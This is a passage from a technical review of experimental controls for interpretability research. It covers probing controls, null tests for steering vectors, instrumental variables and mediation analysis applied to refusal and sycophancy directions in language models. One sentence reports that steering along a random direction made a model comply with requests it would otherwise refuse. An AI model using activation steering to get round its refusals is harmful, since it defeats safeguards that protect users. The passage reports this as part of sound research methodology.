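For the test-prompt probe, the target is again purpose and the nuisance is exam layout. Suppose the two agree in 90% of texts, and a model's activations encode the layout but not the purpose. With the same noise as in the earlier examples (σ = 0.5), a difference-of-means probe for purpose still has an AUROC of 0.84, because the layout usually matches the label. The table compares this model with one that represents both attributes equally strongly, in orthogonal directions.

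| Training and test | Model represents only layout | Model represents purpose and layout |
|---|---|---|
| real labels | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| labels shuffled over all texts | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| real labels, randomized network that carries neither attribute | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| labels shuffled only among texts with the same layout | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| no network, classification by layout alone | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Abdelwahab and colleagues shuffled the labels over all texts, which broke the labels' link to both layout and purpose. The probe then scored 0.50 for both models, so this control rules out only that the probe was fitting noise.

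Shuffling labels within each layout preserves the correlation between label and layout. Nine in ten exam-style texts still have the label "test", but which ones they are no longer depends on their purpose. If the model represents only layout, a probe can predict the shuffled labels as well as the real ones, which reveals the confounding. This control requires the texts to be labelled by layout. It also fails when purpose and layout always agree, because all texts with the same layout then have the same label and shuffling changes nothing, which is the positivity problem again.

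### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a different use of random labels, which they illustrated with part-of-speech tagging. A control task assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and keeps that tag wherever the word appears. No language model can have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

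This control shares one bias with the real task, the probe's access to word identity. A small neural network used as a probe was 97.1% accurate on random representations of words and 97.0% on the second layer of ELMo, an early language model. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer added nothing. But probes on that layer were 10.8 percentage points more selective than probes on the random representations, which suggests that they depended less on memorized words.

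The random tags have no link to topic or layout, so high selectivity doesn't rule out those confounders. In a dataset of whole texts, the source often takes the place of the word, so assigning labels to sources at random would show how well a probe can do by recognizing where a text came from. Sorting Devbunova's four sources into meaningless groups, as suggested earlier, would be a control task of this kind.

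### Randomized networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found regions that appeared to respond. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on a version of BERT with all its weights random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the model, averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens, and correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with the reviewer's sentiment. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, as about 5% would by chance, and the researchers don't expect them to survive a correction for multiple tests. A linear probe on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than guessing.

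A correction for multiple tests would not necessarily remove the probe's success, because a random network still gives each word its own vector. Averaging these vectors preserves a scrambled count of the words in the sentence, and from that a probe can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews. The paper's remedy is to randomize the network B times, train the same probe each time and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

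With B = 100, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applied this test to three tasks:

- For sentiment, using 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The difference did grow in later layers.
- For parts of speech, using 500 sentences, only the middle layers of BERT beat the random networks.
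- For the latitude and longitude of places, the researchers randomized the layers of Pythia-160m but kept its trained word vectors. Those vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance, roughly 100 standard deviations above guessing. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the last trained layers exceeded the random ones by about 25 standard deviations.

The sentiment result shows that this probe's accuracy is weak evidence that BERT has learned about sentiment, but it does not rule out that BERT has. In the geography task, much of the information was already in the word vectors, and the 25 standard deviations measure how much the trained layers add beyond what random layers preserve.

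A significant result does not rule out confounding. Trained networks learn to represent tone, difficulty and many other attributes that a random network may barely carry. If one of these attributes correlates with the label, the trained network can beat all 100 random ones without representing the target. In the example above, a random network that preserved the layout signal at a fifth of its strength would have an AUROC of only 0.59, and the trained network would easily pass the test with its 0.84. The control is more useful when the nuisance is in the words themselves. For example, the option letters in an exam question would probably be readable in a random network too, and a high score there would suggest that vocabulary separates the classes.

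*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several other null models, including partly trained networks and random rotations of the activations. A rotation is useless for testing a linear probe that is retrained on the rotated activations, because the probe's weights rotate too. For a difference-of-means probe or ordinary penalized logistic regression, the accuracy stays exactly the same.

### Text-only baselines

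Another control predicts the label from simple features of the text, without using the language model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used this control to study questions that a model either refuses or answers wrongly. A probe predicted which would happen from the activation at the last prompt token. The baselines used the question's words, subject area, expected difficulty, and numerical features such as length.

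On the questions that each model refused or answered wrongly (549 of the benchmark's 784 for Qwen3-1.7B), the probe beat the strongest baseline by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the 2.2-point margin was within the variation between test folds. A second probe on Qwen shows why the comparison matters. It identified questions about events after the model's training cutoff with 98.2% accuracy, but text features alone reached 95.2%, because nearly all such questions name a year. Kazei points out that the probe's figure is the best of 29 layers and the baseline's is the best of four, so selection can produce a margin of a point or two.

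Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger baseline in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, which studies whether models anticipate events in the stories they write. They labelled 23,355 events in 2,000 stories from four models by type, such as a change in a relationship. At the end of each event, they predicted the types of later events with a probe on the activations and, as the baseline, a classifier on text embeddings (vectors from a separate model that summarize the text so far). They scored both by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

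The probes predicted event types better than the base rate for at least four events ahead, but they beat both main text baselines only for the next event, by 0.041 to 0.090. An additional baseline that used only recent text was stronger than both main baselines for three of the models, and using it for comparison would cut Qwen's advantage from 0.041 to 0.034.

The activations are computed from text, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier could match any probe. A probe's advantage is therefore always relative to a particular baseline. If a probe beats a baseline, the baseline's features don't account for all of the probe's accuracy, but the rest could come from a nuisance that the baseline misses, such as tone. A high-scoring baseline doesn't prove that the probe is confounded either. As the table shows, layout alone can reach 0.90 on a dataset where the model also represents the purpose.

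### Placebo edits

*Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes the placebo test used in political science and economics, which looks for an association that should be absent if the design's assumptions hold. The equivalent for a probe is a placebo edit, a rewrite of the text that changes neither the target nor the suspected nuisance. Klein's synonym replacements are an example, and they barely moved most scores.

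A placebo edit has to share the side effects of the real edit. Suppose an edit that changes the layout alters 12 words and moves a probe's score by 0.24, while a placebo edit alters 3 words and moves it by 0.06. Both edits move the score by 0.02 per word, so the larger shift could be due to more rewriting. A better placebo would alter about 12 words in the same part of the text, and the same person or model would write both edits. Comparing the two could then rule out the amount of rewriting as the explanation. It couldn't rule out a side effect that only the real edit has, such as making a request more formal while changing its layout.

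### Why random directions are an easy comparison

The usual control for a steering vector is a random vector of the same length. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) used this control for three vectors that make Qwen3-4B decline to answer, one each from ambiguous questions, questions about fictional entities and harmful requests. The random vectors had no clear effect, and the paper concludes that the specific direction of its vectors makes the model decline.

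In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√d, which was 0.02 in this experiment. A random vector therefore has almost no component along the target direction or any nuisance direction. The control rules out the explanation that adding nearly any vector of this length would make the model decline. It provides little evidence about how specific the direction is, and other results in the same study suggest that it is not very specific. The most effective vectors for fictional entities and harmful requests had a cosine of only 0.19, yet steering with either kind also changed how often the model declined the other kinds of question.

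### SteerCheck

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, made the comparison much more demanding. They tested a difference-of-means vector against sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, using 128 questions and measuring the log-odds of the desired answer. They first gave every direction the same side effects. For each one, they chose the strength c at which the model's predictions on unrelated prompts shifted by about 0.1, measured by the KL divergence between the two probability distributions. For a small push along a direction v, this shift is approximately

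KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv,

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to a push in each direction. If vᵀFv is four times as large for one direction as for another, that direction gets half the strength. Vectors of equal length would disturb the model by different amounts.

Luo and colleagues compared the steering vector with 960 null directions, 320 from each of three families. Isotropic directions point anywhere in the activation space. PCA directions are random mixtures of the eight directions in which the activations vary most. To make each sign-randomized direction, they took the difference between the two activations in each training pair, reversed it with 50% probability, and averaged the results.

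The steering vector raised the log-odds by 4.23 on average. To pass, it needed a p-value below 0.01 against each of the three families, after correcting for the three tests.

| Family | 95th percentile of effects | Directions that beat 4.23 | Adjusted p | Cosine with steering vector above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| isotropic | 2.349 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| PCA | 3.841 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
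| sign-randomized | 4.115 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

The steering vector failed against the sign-randomized family, but the four directions that beat it were close to being copies of it, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93. Within this family, the rank correlation between a direction's effect and its cosine with the steering vector was 0.94.

One might expect the coin tosses to cancel the target. They do make the average much shorter, but the researchers then rescale every direction to the same KL divergence, so only its orientation matters. Let u be the direction of the steering vector. The typical size of the cosine is then about

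A = rms(d · u) / rms(length of d),

where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. If each difference has length 1, with 0.6 of it along u and the rest scattered, the randomized average over n pairs has a typical length of 1/√n and a typical component of 0.6/√n along u. The √n cancels, so collecting more pairs does not help. In the sycophancy data A was 0.61, and the measured spread of the cosines was 0.58. Across 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, the simulated spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

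In the ideal case, every pair would differ in exactly the same way, and each sign-randomized direction would be either the steering vector or its exact reverse. About half of them would match the vector's effect, so the cleanest possible vector would fail the test. Luo and colleagues stress that the test is still valid despite this overlap. It assumes that, without a real association, either member of a pair could equally well have been the positive one, and the overlap does not contradict this. But a failure does not by itself show that there is no real association.

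The isotropic comparison is too lenient for the opposite reason. Directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the steering vector had 73% of its effect on average, and those near 0.5 had 85%. These averages pool the three families, which differ in more than cosine, but they suggest many other directions would also have had larger effects than the isotropic family.

Neither family of controls tests whether the vector includes a nuisance variable. If purpose and layout vary together in the training pairs, every difference d contains both, and reversing its sign reverses both, while the isotropic directions contain neither. A control with the same layout bias could be computed from exam-style and free-form prompts that share a purpose, then applied at the same KL divergence. This control would have revealed the problem in the earlier invented example, where layout accounted for 16 of the 20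 points of extra refusals.

### The tail test and the positive controls

An average can hide questions on which steering backfires, so Luo and colleagues also compared the seventh-smallest of the 128 effects, which is close to the fifth percentile. It was −1.5 for the steering vector, which failed this test against all three families (adjusted p-values of 0.79 to 0.97), so the overall result was negative.

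Failing a test means little if no vector could pass it. A positive control checks whether a test can detect an effect where one should appear. The researchers chose a vector that makes a model continue English text in French, and applied both tests with 512 items and 999 directions per family. The French vector passed both tests in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A comparison vector against toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of these three passes held when the researchers slightly relaxed the assumption about the pairs.

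The passes show that a vector can pass the tail test, although switching languages is a conspicuous change and the test might still miss a subtler effect. They are less reassuring about the sign-randomized family, because this later study balanced the signs within blocks of 16 pairs. Balancing exactly cancels any component that all pairs share equally, so the comparison was probably easier than the one the sycophancy vector had failed.

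Another of their controls tested whether the vector against sycophancy simply makes a model contradict the user. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with the user wrong and one with the user right. Across two models and two scoring methods, steering always raised the correct answer's score when the user was wrong. In three of the four cases it also lowered that score when the user was right, by 0.13 to 0.29, so the control exposed a real problem with the scores. But the scores did not predict what the models wrote. In free text, according to human raters, steering made DeepSeek state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often to users who were wrong, with no loss for those who were right. Qwen's gain of 1.6 points could be chance.

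### When a random direction has an effect

The isotropic directions in SteerCheck raised the log-odds by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the steering vector's effect, although their average cosine with it was almost zero, so they were not neutral. Jung and colleagues found a similar problem when they steered stories by OLMo-3.1-32B towards or away from social events, such as new friendships or conflicts. The table shows the change in the share of social events, in percentage points, at the two highest steering strengths, with 100 stories per condition.

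| Strength | Towards social events | Away from social events | One random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

The random direction was orthogonal to the steering vector, and the 95% intervals for its effects exclude zero. With only one random direction, we can't tell whether steering strongly in any direction reduces social events or whether this one happened to contain something relevant. Kazei's results also depended on which random direction was drawn. Three random directions had no effect at moderate strength, but at high strength one of them made a model comply with some requests it would otherwise refuse.

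Reversing the steering vector helps to separate the two possibilities. Suppose steering has a part a that changes sign with the vector and a part g that any push in either direction produces. Then

effect of +v = a + g and effect of −v = −a + g.

Jung and colleagues' figures give a = 20.7 and g = −3.6 at strength 16, and a = 29.4 and g = −3.3 at strength 32. Most of the effect therefore depends on the sign of the vector. But reversing the vector also reverses any nuisance in it, so the nuisance remains part of a.

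One way to correct a steering result is to subtract the average effect of random directions. *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (Wu, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) examines when such corrections are legitimate. It considers combining one experiment with many observational studies whose biases are unknown. If researchers estimate the average bias from those same studies, the combined estimate is identical to the experiment's but appears more precise. Studies whose true effect is known to be zero can supply the missing information about bias, provided that their biases come from the same distribution as those of the other studies.

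SteerCheck's figures suggest that random directions may not meet this condition. Subtracting their average effect of 1.12 from the steering vector's 4.23 leaves 3.11. But the reversed steering vector had an effect of −3.90, which gives g = 0.17 and a = 4.07. The steering vector therefore seems to have caused much less general disturbance than a typical random one.

The most informative control may be to produce the suspected cause directly. Kazei's steering vector made Qwen3-1.7B begin almost all its wrong answers with words typical of a refusal, such as "As of", but only about 30% became actual refusals. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its activations, produced about the same share of refusals. The vector therefore seems to cause refusals by changing the opening words, which testing random directions would not have revealed.

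### What each control excludes

| Control | Rival explanation it can exclude | Rival explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| labels shuffled over all texts | the probe fits noise | any nuisance that tracks the label |
| control task | the probe memorizes labels word by word | topic, layout and other attributes of whole texts |
| labels shuffled within groups | the nuisance that defines the groups | nuisances without labels |
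| randomized network | an untrained network carries enough information | nuisances that the model learned to represent |
| text-only baseline | the baseline's features are enough | features that the baseline misses |
| placebo edit | any rewriting of this size moves the score | side effects of the real edit alone |
| isotropic directions | nearly any push of this size has the effect | nuisances in the vector, and similar directions that work as well |
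| sign-randomized directions | arbitrary orientations of the same pairs work as well | nuisances that vary with the target in every pair |
| reversed vector | a disturbance that is the same in both directions | nuisances in the vector |
| vector for the nuisance alone | the named nuisance produces the effect | other nuisances |
| prompts in which the user is right | the vector makes the model contradict users | other side effects |
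| forced opening words | the vector only chooses how the answer begins | nuisances that affect the rest of the answer |

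## Can instrumental variables isolate the effect of an internal representation?

A negative control can expose a bias, but it does not provide the estimate an unbiased study would have given. Economists can estimate an effect even when nobody has measured the confounder by using an instrumental variable, or instrument. An instrument shifts the exposure, shares no cause with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the exposure. The whole prompt confounds the relation between an activation and the model's answer. Researchers can't adjust for a whole prompt, but they can easily randomize a small edit to it, so the method looks promising for activations.

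### How a reminder letter measures the effect of a vaccine

Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, explains the method with an experiment on flu vaccination. Researchers sent randomly chosen physicians a letter encouraging them to vaccinate their patients. Among the 2,861 patients, the vaccinated and the unvaccinated went to hospital for flu-related reasons at the same rate, 8.5%. That comparison could hide a benefit of vaccination, since physicians may vaccinate their frailest patients first.

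The letter makes another comparison possible. Physicians who received it vaccinated 30.77% of their patients, against 18.93% for the others, and 7.81% of their patients went to hospital, against 9.29%. If the letter could prevent hospital visits only by increasing vaccination, the extra vaccinations must account for the whole difference. Dividing one change by the other gives the Wald ratio:

(change in outcome) / (change in exposure) = (7.81 − 9.29) / (30.77 − 18.93) = −0.125.

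Vaccination would thus cut the risk by 12.5 percentage points, though the standard error of 9 points means that the true effect could be zero. In the framework of Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, this reading depends on four assumptions:

- Relevance: the letter changes how many patients get the vaccine.
- Independence: the letter shares no cause with hospital visits, which the random draw ensures.
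- Exclusion: the letter affects hospital visits only through vaccination.
- Monotonicity: the letter makes no patient less likely to get the vaccine.

Even then, the ratio measures the effect only for patients whose vaccination depended on the letter. These patients, called compliers, make up 12% of the total. About 19% would have got the vaccine with or without the letter, and 69% would have gone without it either way. Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, proved that under these assumptions the ratio equals the average effect among compliers, known as the local average treatment effect.

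Exclusion is usually the hardest assumption to defend. Imbens and Angrist point out that randomizing the instrument does not guarantee it and that the data cannot confirm it. Their example is the Vietnam-era draft lottery, which economists have used to estimate how military service affects later earnings. If a man's lottery number affected his earnings in any way other than through service, the estimate would be wrong.

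The data can sometimes cast doubt on the exclusion assumption. In the flu experiment, the same arithmetic implies that 12.0% of compliers would go to hospital without the vaccine and −0.5% with it. A negative rate is impossible. This one is small enough to be chance, but Imbens cautions that the data may not fit the assumption. For example, a physician who received the letter might also have protected patients in other ways.

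### A prompt edit as an instrument

Suppose a researcher suspects that a direction found by an evaluation-awareness probe makes a model refuse requests. Let A be the activation's position along that direction at the prompt's last token in one layer, measured in standard deviations (SD). The researcher runs each request twice, once with a sentence presenting it as a test and once with a sentence presenting it as a user's need. The test sentence raises A by 0.5 SD on average and refusals from 30% to 40%. The Wald estimate is

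10 points / 0.5 SD = 20 points per SD.

The researcher can measure relevance directly, and independence holds because every request gets both sentences. Monotonicity is easier to check than in medicine because the researcher knows A for both versions of each request and can count the requests where A falls.

Such requests can do serious damage. Say the test sentence raises A by 1 SD on 75% of requests and lowers it by 1 SD on the other 25%, so the average shift is still 0.5. If each SD of A adds 8 points of refusal in the larger group and 24 in the smaller one, the total change in refusals is

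0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 24 = 0,

and the ratio is zero even though A increases refusal on every request.

When the edit raises A on every request, the ratio is a weighted average of the effects, with more weight on requests where A shifts further. If half the requests shift by 0.9 SD and have an effect of 6 points per SD, and half shift by 0.1 SD and have an effect of 26, the ratio is 8, while the plain average of the effects is 16. The ratio also applies only to the range over which the edit moves A, a limit that holds for graded exposures in general, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. An estimate based on a shift of half an SD is weak evidence about a steering vector that moves the activation by 10 SDs.

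### Why a text edit has other routes

The estimate of 20 assumes that the test sentence affects refusal only through A. If 6 of the 10 points come by other routes, A accounts for 4, and the true effect is 4/0.5 = 8 points per SD. In general,

Wald ratio = true effect + (effect by other routes) / (shift in A).

Here the second term is 6/0.5 = 12, more than half of the estimate.

Other routes are almost unavoidable with text, because a prompt can affect the answer through any direction or token position that the probe doesn't read. For example, the test sentence may also shift the activation along directions for formality, danger or exam layout. If the researcher measures A at layer 14 but attention doesn't move information from the sentence's tokens to the last token until layer 20, the sentence can affect the answer without passing through A.

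A subtler edit may also move A less, so it is not necessarily better. The table keeps the true effect at 8 points per SD and the effect by other routes at 6 points.

| Shift in A | Refusals added through A | Refusals added by other routes | Wald estimate per SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 SD | 4 points | 6 points | 20 points |
| 0.25 SD | 2 points | 6 points | 32 points |
| 0.1 SD | 0.8 points | 6 points | 68 points |
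| 0.05 SD | 0.4 points | 6 points | 128 points |

A weak instrument, one that barely moves the exposure, magnifies any violation of exclusion. It also makes the estimate unstable, because the estimate is a ratio that divides by the shift in the exposure. If that shift has a standard error of 0.05 SD, a shift of 0.5 SD has a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 0.6. For a shift of 0.05 SD, the interval is about −0.05 to 0.15, so even the sign of the ratio is uncertain.

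*Instrumental variables for implementation science* warns that weak instruments may also introduce bias. If the researcher runs only one version of each request, chosen by a coin toss, one group will by chance contain slightly more dangerous requests, which may raise both A and refusals. When the edit hardly moves A, this chance difference accounts for much of the change in both A and refusals, and the ratio drifts towards the ordinary confounded association. Running both versions of every request removes the chance difference but not the other routes.

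Comparing estimates from several edits reveals only some violations. If one wording gives 20 points per SD and another gives 8, then either at least one also affects the outcome by routes other than A, or A's effect differs between the requests in which each wording changes A. But sentences that announce a test probably have similar side effects. If each adds 12 points by other routes for every SD by which it raises A, the estimates will all be 20 even though A's true effect is 8.

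### Holding the direction still

With access to the activations, a researcher can test exclusion directly. The researcher runs the edited prompt but resets A to the value a₀ that it had without the edit. If the edited prompt gives the value a₁ and w is the direction, scaled to length 1, this means replacing h with

h + (a₀ − a₁)w,

with a₀ and a₁ in the activation's own units. If A were the only route, refusals would return to 30%. In the example they fall only to 36%, so 6 points come by other routes, and the corrected estimate is (10 − 6)/0.5 = 8.

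But the reset is itself an intervention on A. A researcher who can reset A on edited prompts can also raise it on unedited ones and count the refusals. This measures the effect of A without an instrument or an exclusion assumption about the text. Imbens describes instrumental variables as a method for a "second-best setting", in which the researcher would have preferred a well-designed experiment, but a researcher with an open model can run that experiment.

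One could still describe steering in instrumental variable terms. *An introduction to instrumental variable assumptions, validation and estimation* calls random assignment in a trial an ideal instrument. The steering strength α plays the same role when the steering vector is w, because it shifts A by a known amount and, at that layer and token, changes nothing orthogonal to w. The Wald ratio is then the ordinary steering effect per unit of A.

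Researchers who have this access tend to intervene directly. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) first looks for features associated with successful reasoning in a model's own outputs, a step it describes as observational. It then tests those features by adding a vector to the residual stream and measuring how the answers change. It counts a set of features as sufficient if activating them improves reasoning in a language with little training data, and as necessary if suppressing them worsens reasoning in a language with plenty. These are working definitions, and a set can meet the second even if other features matter as much.

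### Mediation analysis

Measuring how much of an edit's effect passes through A is a form of causal mediation analysis, which divides a total effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that bypasses it. Write y(x, a) for the refusal rate when the prompt is x and the researcher sets A to a on each prompt. Four sets of runs are enough:

| Prompt | Value of A | Refusals |
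|---|---|---|
| unedited | from the unedited prompt | 30% |
| edited | from the edited prompt | 40% |
| edited | from the unedited prompt | 36% |
| unedited | from the edited prompt | 33% |

With x₀ for the unedited prompt and x₁ for the edited one,

total effect = y(x₁, a₁) − y(x₀, a₀) = 10 points

direct effect = y(x₁, a₀) − y(x₀, a₀) = 6 points

indirect effect = y(x₀, a₁) − y(x₀, a₀) = 3 points.

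The missing point of refusal comes from an interaction. Raising A by half an SD adds 4 points when the test sentence is present and 3 when it is absent, so the effect of A is 8 points per SD on edited prompts and 6 on unedited ones. A single Wald ratio can't show this difference, even after the correction for other routes.

In medicine, estimating the last two rows of the table requires strong assumptions, because researchers can't send a patient's physician the letter and also set the patient's vaccination status to what it would have been without the letter. They have to infer such outcomes from other patients, which is valid only if no unmeasured factor affects both the mediator and the outcome. In a network, they can run both combinations, so they don't need that assumption.

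Resetting A at one layer and token still lets later layers recompute the same information from the test sentence. Refusals produced this way count towards the 6 points, so the "direct" effect bypasses A only at that layer and token and may still depend on the model's recognition of a test. The direction w may also be confounded. If it points partly towards exam layout, both the reset and the Wald ratio reflect a mixture of purpose and layout.

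### Interchange interventions

Resetting A is a special case of an interchange intervention. A researcher runs a model on two inputs, the base and the source, and then repeats the base run with one internal state copied from the source run. For a single direction w, the new activation is

h(base) + [w · h(source) − w · h(base)]w.

In the example, the edited prompt is the base and the unedited one is the source.

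Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, use such swaps to test whether a network works in the way that a simpler causal model describes. One of their examples is a tiny network that reports whether two inputs x₁ and x₂ are both 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂,

and its output is "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1. All four possible inputs give the right answer. The proposed causal model says that h₁ stores the first input and h₂ the second.

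We can test this by copying h₁ from the run on (1, 0), the source, into the run on (0, 1), the base. If the causal model were right, both stored inputs would now be 1 and the output would be "true". But h₁ is 0.45 and h₂ is 0.5, so their sum is 0.95 and the output is "false". Such mismatches occur in 6 of the 32 possible swaps, which gives an interchange accuracy of 81.25%. Geiger and colleagues then trained the network on the outcome of a swap, and a single update raised the accuracy to 100% without changing the network's answers when nothing is swapped.

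No input to the original network produces the pair (0.45, 0.5). Swaps can therefore create unnatural activations, as steering can. Combining an edited prompt with an unedited value of A can also create them.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, deal with other routes by averaging over them. They acknowledge that a model's output also depends on parts of the input that do not feed into the variable V they have located, and they call these parts background variables, B. They copy V from the prompt of interest into runs on many other prompts and average the results:

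P(Y | V) = average over B of P(Y | V, B).

Because they draw the other prompts independently, V no longer varies with the background, as in a randomized trial. They used the average to predict whether a model would answer correctly on unusual prompts, such as a question about a price range with a lira sign in place of the dollar sign. This improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods, which is some evidence that swaps identify variables the model also relies on outside the original prompts.

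These methods replace the exclusion assumption with assumptions about the intervention. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three for copying activations: the chosen components include all the causal pathways, the copy does not activate pathways that are normally dormant, and the measured behaviour reflects the property of interest. Researchers need the first only if they claim to have found the whole mechanism. They can estimate the effect of A even when other pathways exist, as the table of refusals shows. Lin and Liu follow the example of econometrics in calling for stated assumptions, but they don't propose using instrumental variables on language models.

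### The closest existing studies

*Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) uses an instrumental variable to study how readers respond to texts. Its example is whether a military background makes voters view a politician more warmly. Voters may disagree about what counts as a military background, and a voter's own traits may affect both what they notice and how they rate the politician. Imai and Nakamura therefore treat the military background in the text as the instrument, the voter's perception of it as the exposure, and the voter's rating as the outcome.

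Suppose that mentioning military service raises ratings by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and that 80% of voters perceive a military background when the text mentions service and 5% do when it does not (these figures are invented). The effect of perceiving a military background is then 4.5/(0.80 − 0.05) = 6 points among voters who perceive one only when the text mentions service. Imai and Nakamura consider monotonicity reasonable here but warn that exclusion may fail, because a text can influence readers who do not notice the feature. Asking voters what they noticed also draws their attention to the feature if the question comes before the rating.

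The method uses a language model's activations only to adjust for the rest of the text. Llama 3 writes or repeats each biography, and a second network reduces Llama 3's internal representation to a summary of the other features that affect ratings. When applied without the instrument to 5,291 ratings of real biographies, this approach estimated the effect of a military background at 4.9 points (95% interval 1.9 to 8.6). Gui and Veitch's method gave an implausible 45.7 on the same ratings. Its estimated probabilities of a military background were all below 0.01 or above 0.99, a sign that positivity had failed.

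Lin, Lan and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression*, study high-dimensional exposures, such as written records of a patient's treatment. Analysts often compress such an exposure into a short summary before using an instrument. A probe score is an extreme case of such a summary. If a summary omits something that the instrument changes and the outcome depends on, the instrument can affect the outcome without going through the summary, which violates the exclusion restriction.

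Their remedy in the linear case is to regress the exposure on the instruments and keep the directions the instruments move. In a simulation, changes chosen this way improved the outcome, while changes based on the exposure's main directions of variation made it worse. With a single randomized edit as the instrument and activations as the exposure, the method would keep the difference between the average activations with and without the edit, which is again a difference-of-means vector.

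Separating two directions takes at least two instruments. Suppose one edit raises a purpose direction by 0.5 SD, a layout direction by 0.3 SD and refusals by 10 points, and another raises them by 0.1 SD, 0.6 SD and 12.8 points. If there are no other routes, then

0.5p + 0.3q = 10 and 0.1p + 0.6q = 12.8,

which gives p = 8 points per SD for purpose and q = 20 for layout. A researcher could deal with a few named nuisances in this way, but not with thousands of directions at every token.

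Dean, Fields and colleagues (2026) propose constructing an instrument when none is available, in *Towards causal effect estimation with learned instrument representations*. They train a network to split the measured background variables into a confounding part and a part that behaves like an instrument. They advise caution, which is warranted for prompts because everything the network could extract is a feature of the text, and any such feature may affect the answer by several routes. A training objective can enforce statistical patterns that a valid instrument would show, but it can't establish exclusion.

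*Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2021) borrows the two-stage regression of instrumental-variable analysis to improve explanations that account for a prediction in terms of human-labelled concepts. These concepts may vary together with confounding information in the input. The method uses the class label as the instrument and keeps only the part of each concept that the label predicts. This removes confounding that is unrelated to the label, but the nuisance variables in probing datasets vary with the label, so they would remain.

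None of these four studies uses an instrument to estimate how a language model's activations affect its output, and only Bahadori and Heckerman's is about explaining a model's predictions.

### Where an instrument could still help

Instruments are more useful when a researcher can measure the exposure but not set it. Closed models do not always meet this condition. Users can randomize a prompt edit and observe refusals, but without measuring A they cannot calculate the denominator of the Wald ratio and learn only the total effect of the edit. An instrument could help if the developer released probe scores but did not allow steering, or if the exposure were something visible, such as whether the model's written reasoning mentions a test. In the latter case, exclusion would remain doubtful because a prompt edit can affect the answer without affecting whether the reasoning mentions a test.

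Instrumental variables are better suited to studying human outcomes, because researchers can't directly set what a reader notices or believes. A researcher could randomize the steering strength while a model writes replies, measure how confident each reply seems to its reader, and record whether the reader follows the advice. Steering would then be the instrument, perceived confidence the exposure, and the reader's decision the outcome. Exclusion would require steering to affect the decision only through perceived confidence, much like the condition of tight steering. This would fail if steering also made the replies longer and their length helped persuade readers.

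Training data could also provide an instrument. A developer can't directly set how well a model will represent a topic after training, but can randomly decide which documents about the topic go into each training run. This resembles the flu letter, which encouraged vaccination without enforcing it. The representation would be the exposure and a later behaviour the outcome. But each training run counts as one unit, so a study of 20 runs has a sample size of 20, however many prompts it tests. The model would also learn facts and style from the documents, and these could affect the behaviour too. If the trained models are open, intervening on their activations is again the more direct test.

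## Does a sound intervention reveal the mechanism?

When a researcher intervenes on a model's activations along a direction that carries only the target, the measured effect is correct, but different mechanisms could have produced it. This problem differs from confounding, which makes the estimate itself wrong. A mechanism is identifiable only if the evidence and assumptions rule out every alternative, and even a perfectly controlled experiment can leave many possible mechanisms.

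### Two paths to a refusal

A toy network receives an input x, which is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. Two internal units, p and q, each copy x, and the network refuses the request if at least one of them is 1. Ablating a unit sets it to 0, and activating it sets it to 1.

| Request | Intervention | p | q | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | none | 1 | 1 | yes |
| harmful | ablate p | 0 | 1 | yes |
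| harmful | ablate q | 1 | 0 | yes |
| harmful | ablate both | 0 | 0 | no |
| harmless | none | 0 | 0 | no |
| harmless | activate p | 1 | 0 | yes |
| harmless | activate q | 0 | 1 | yes |

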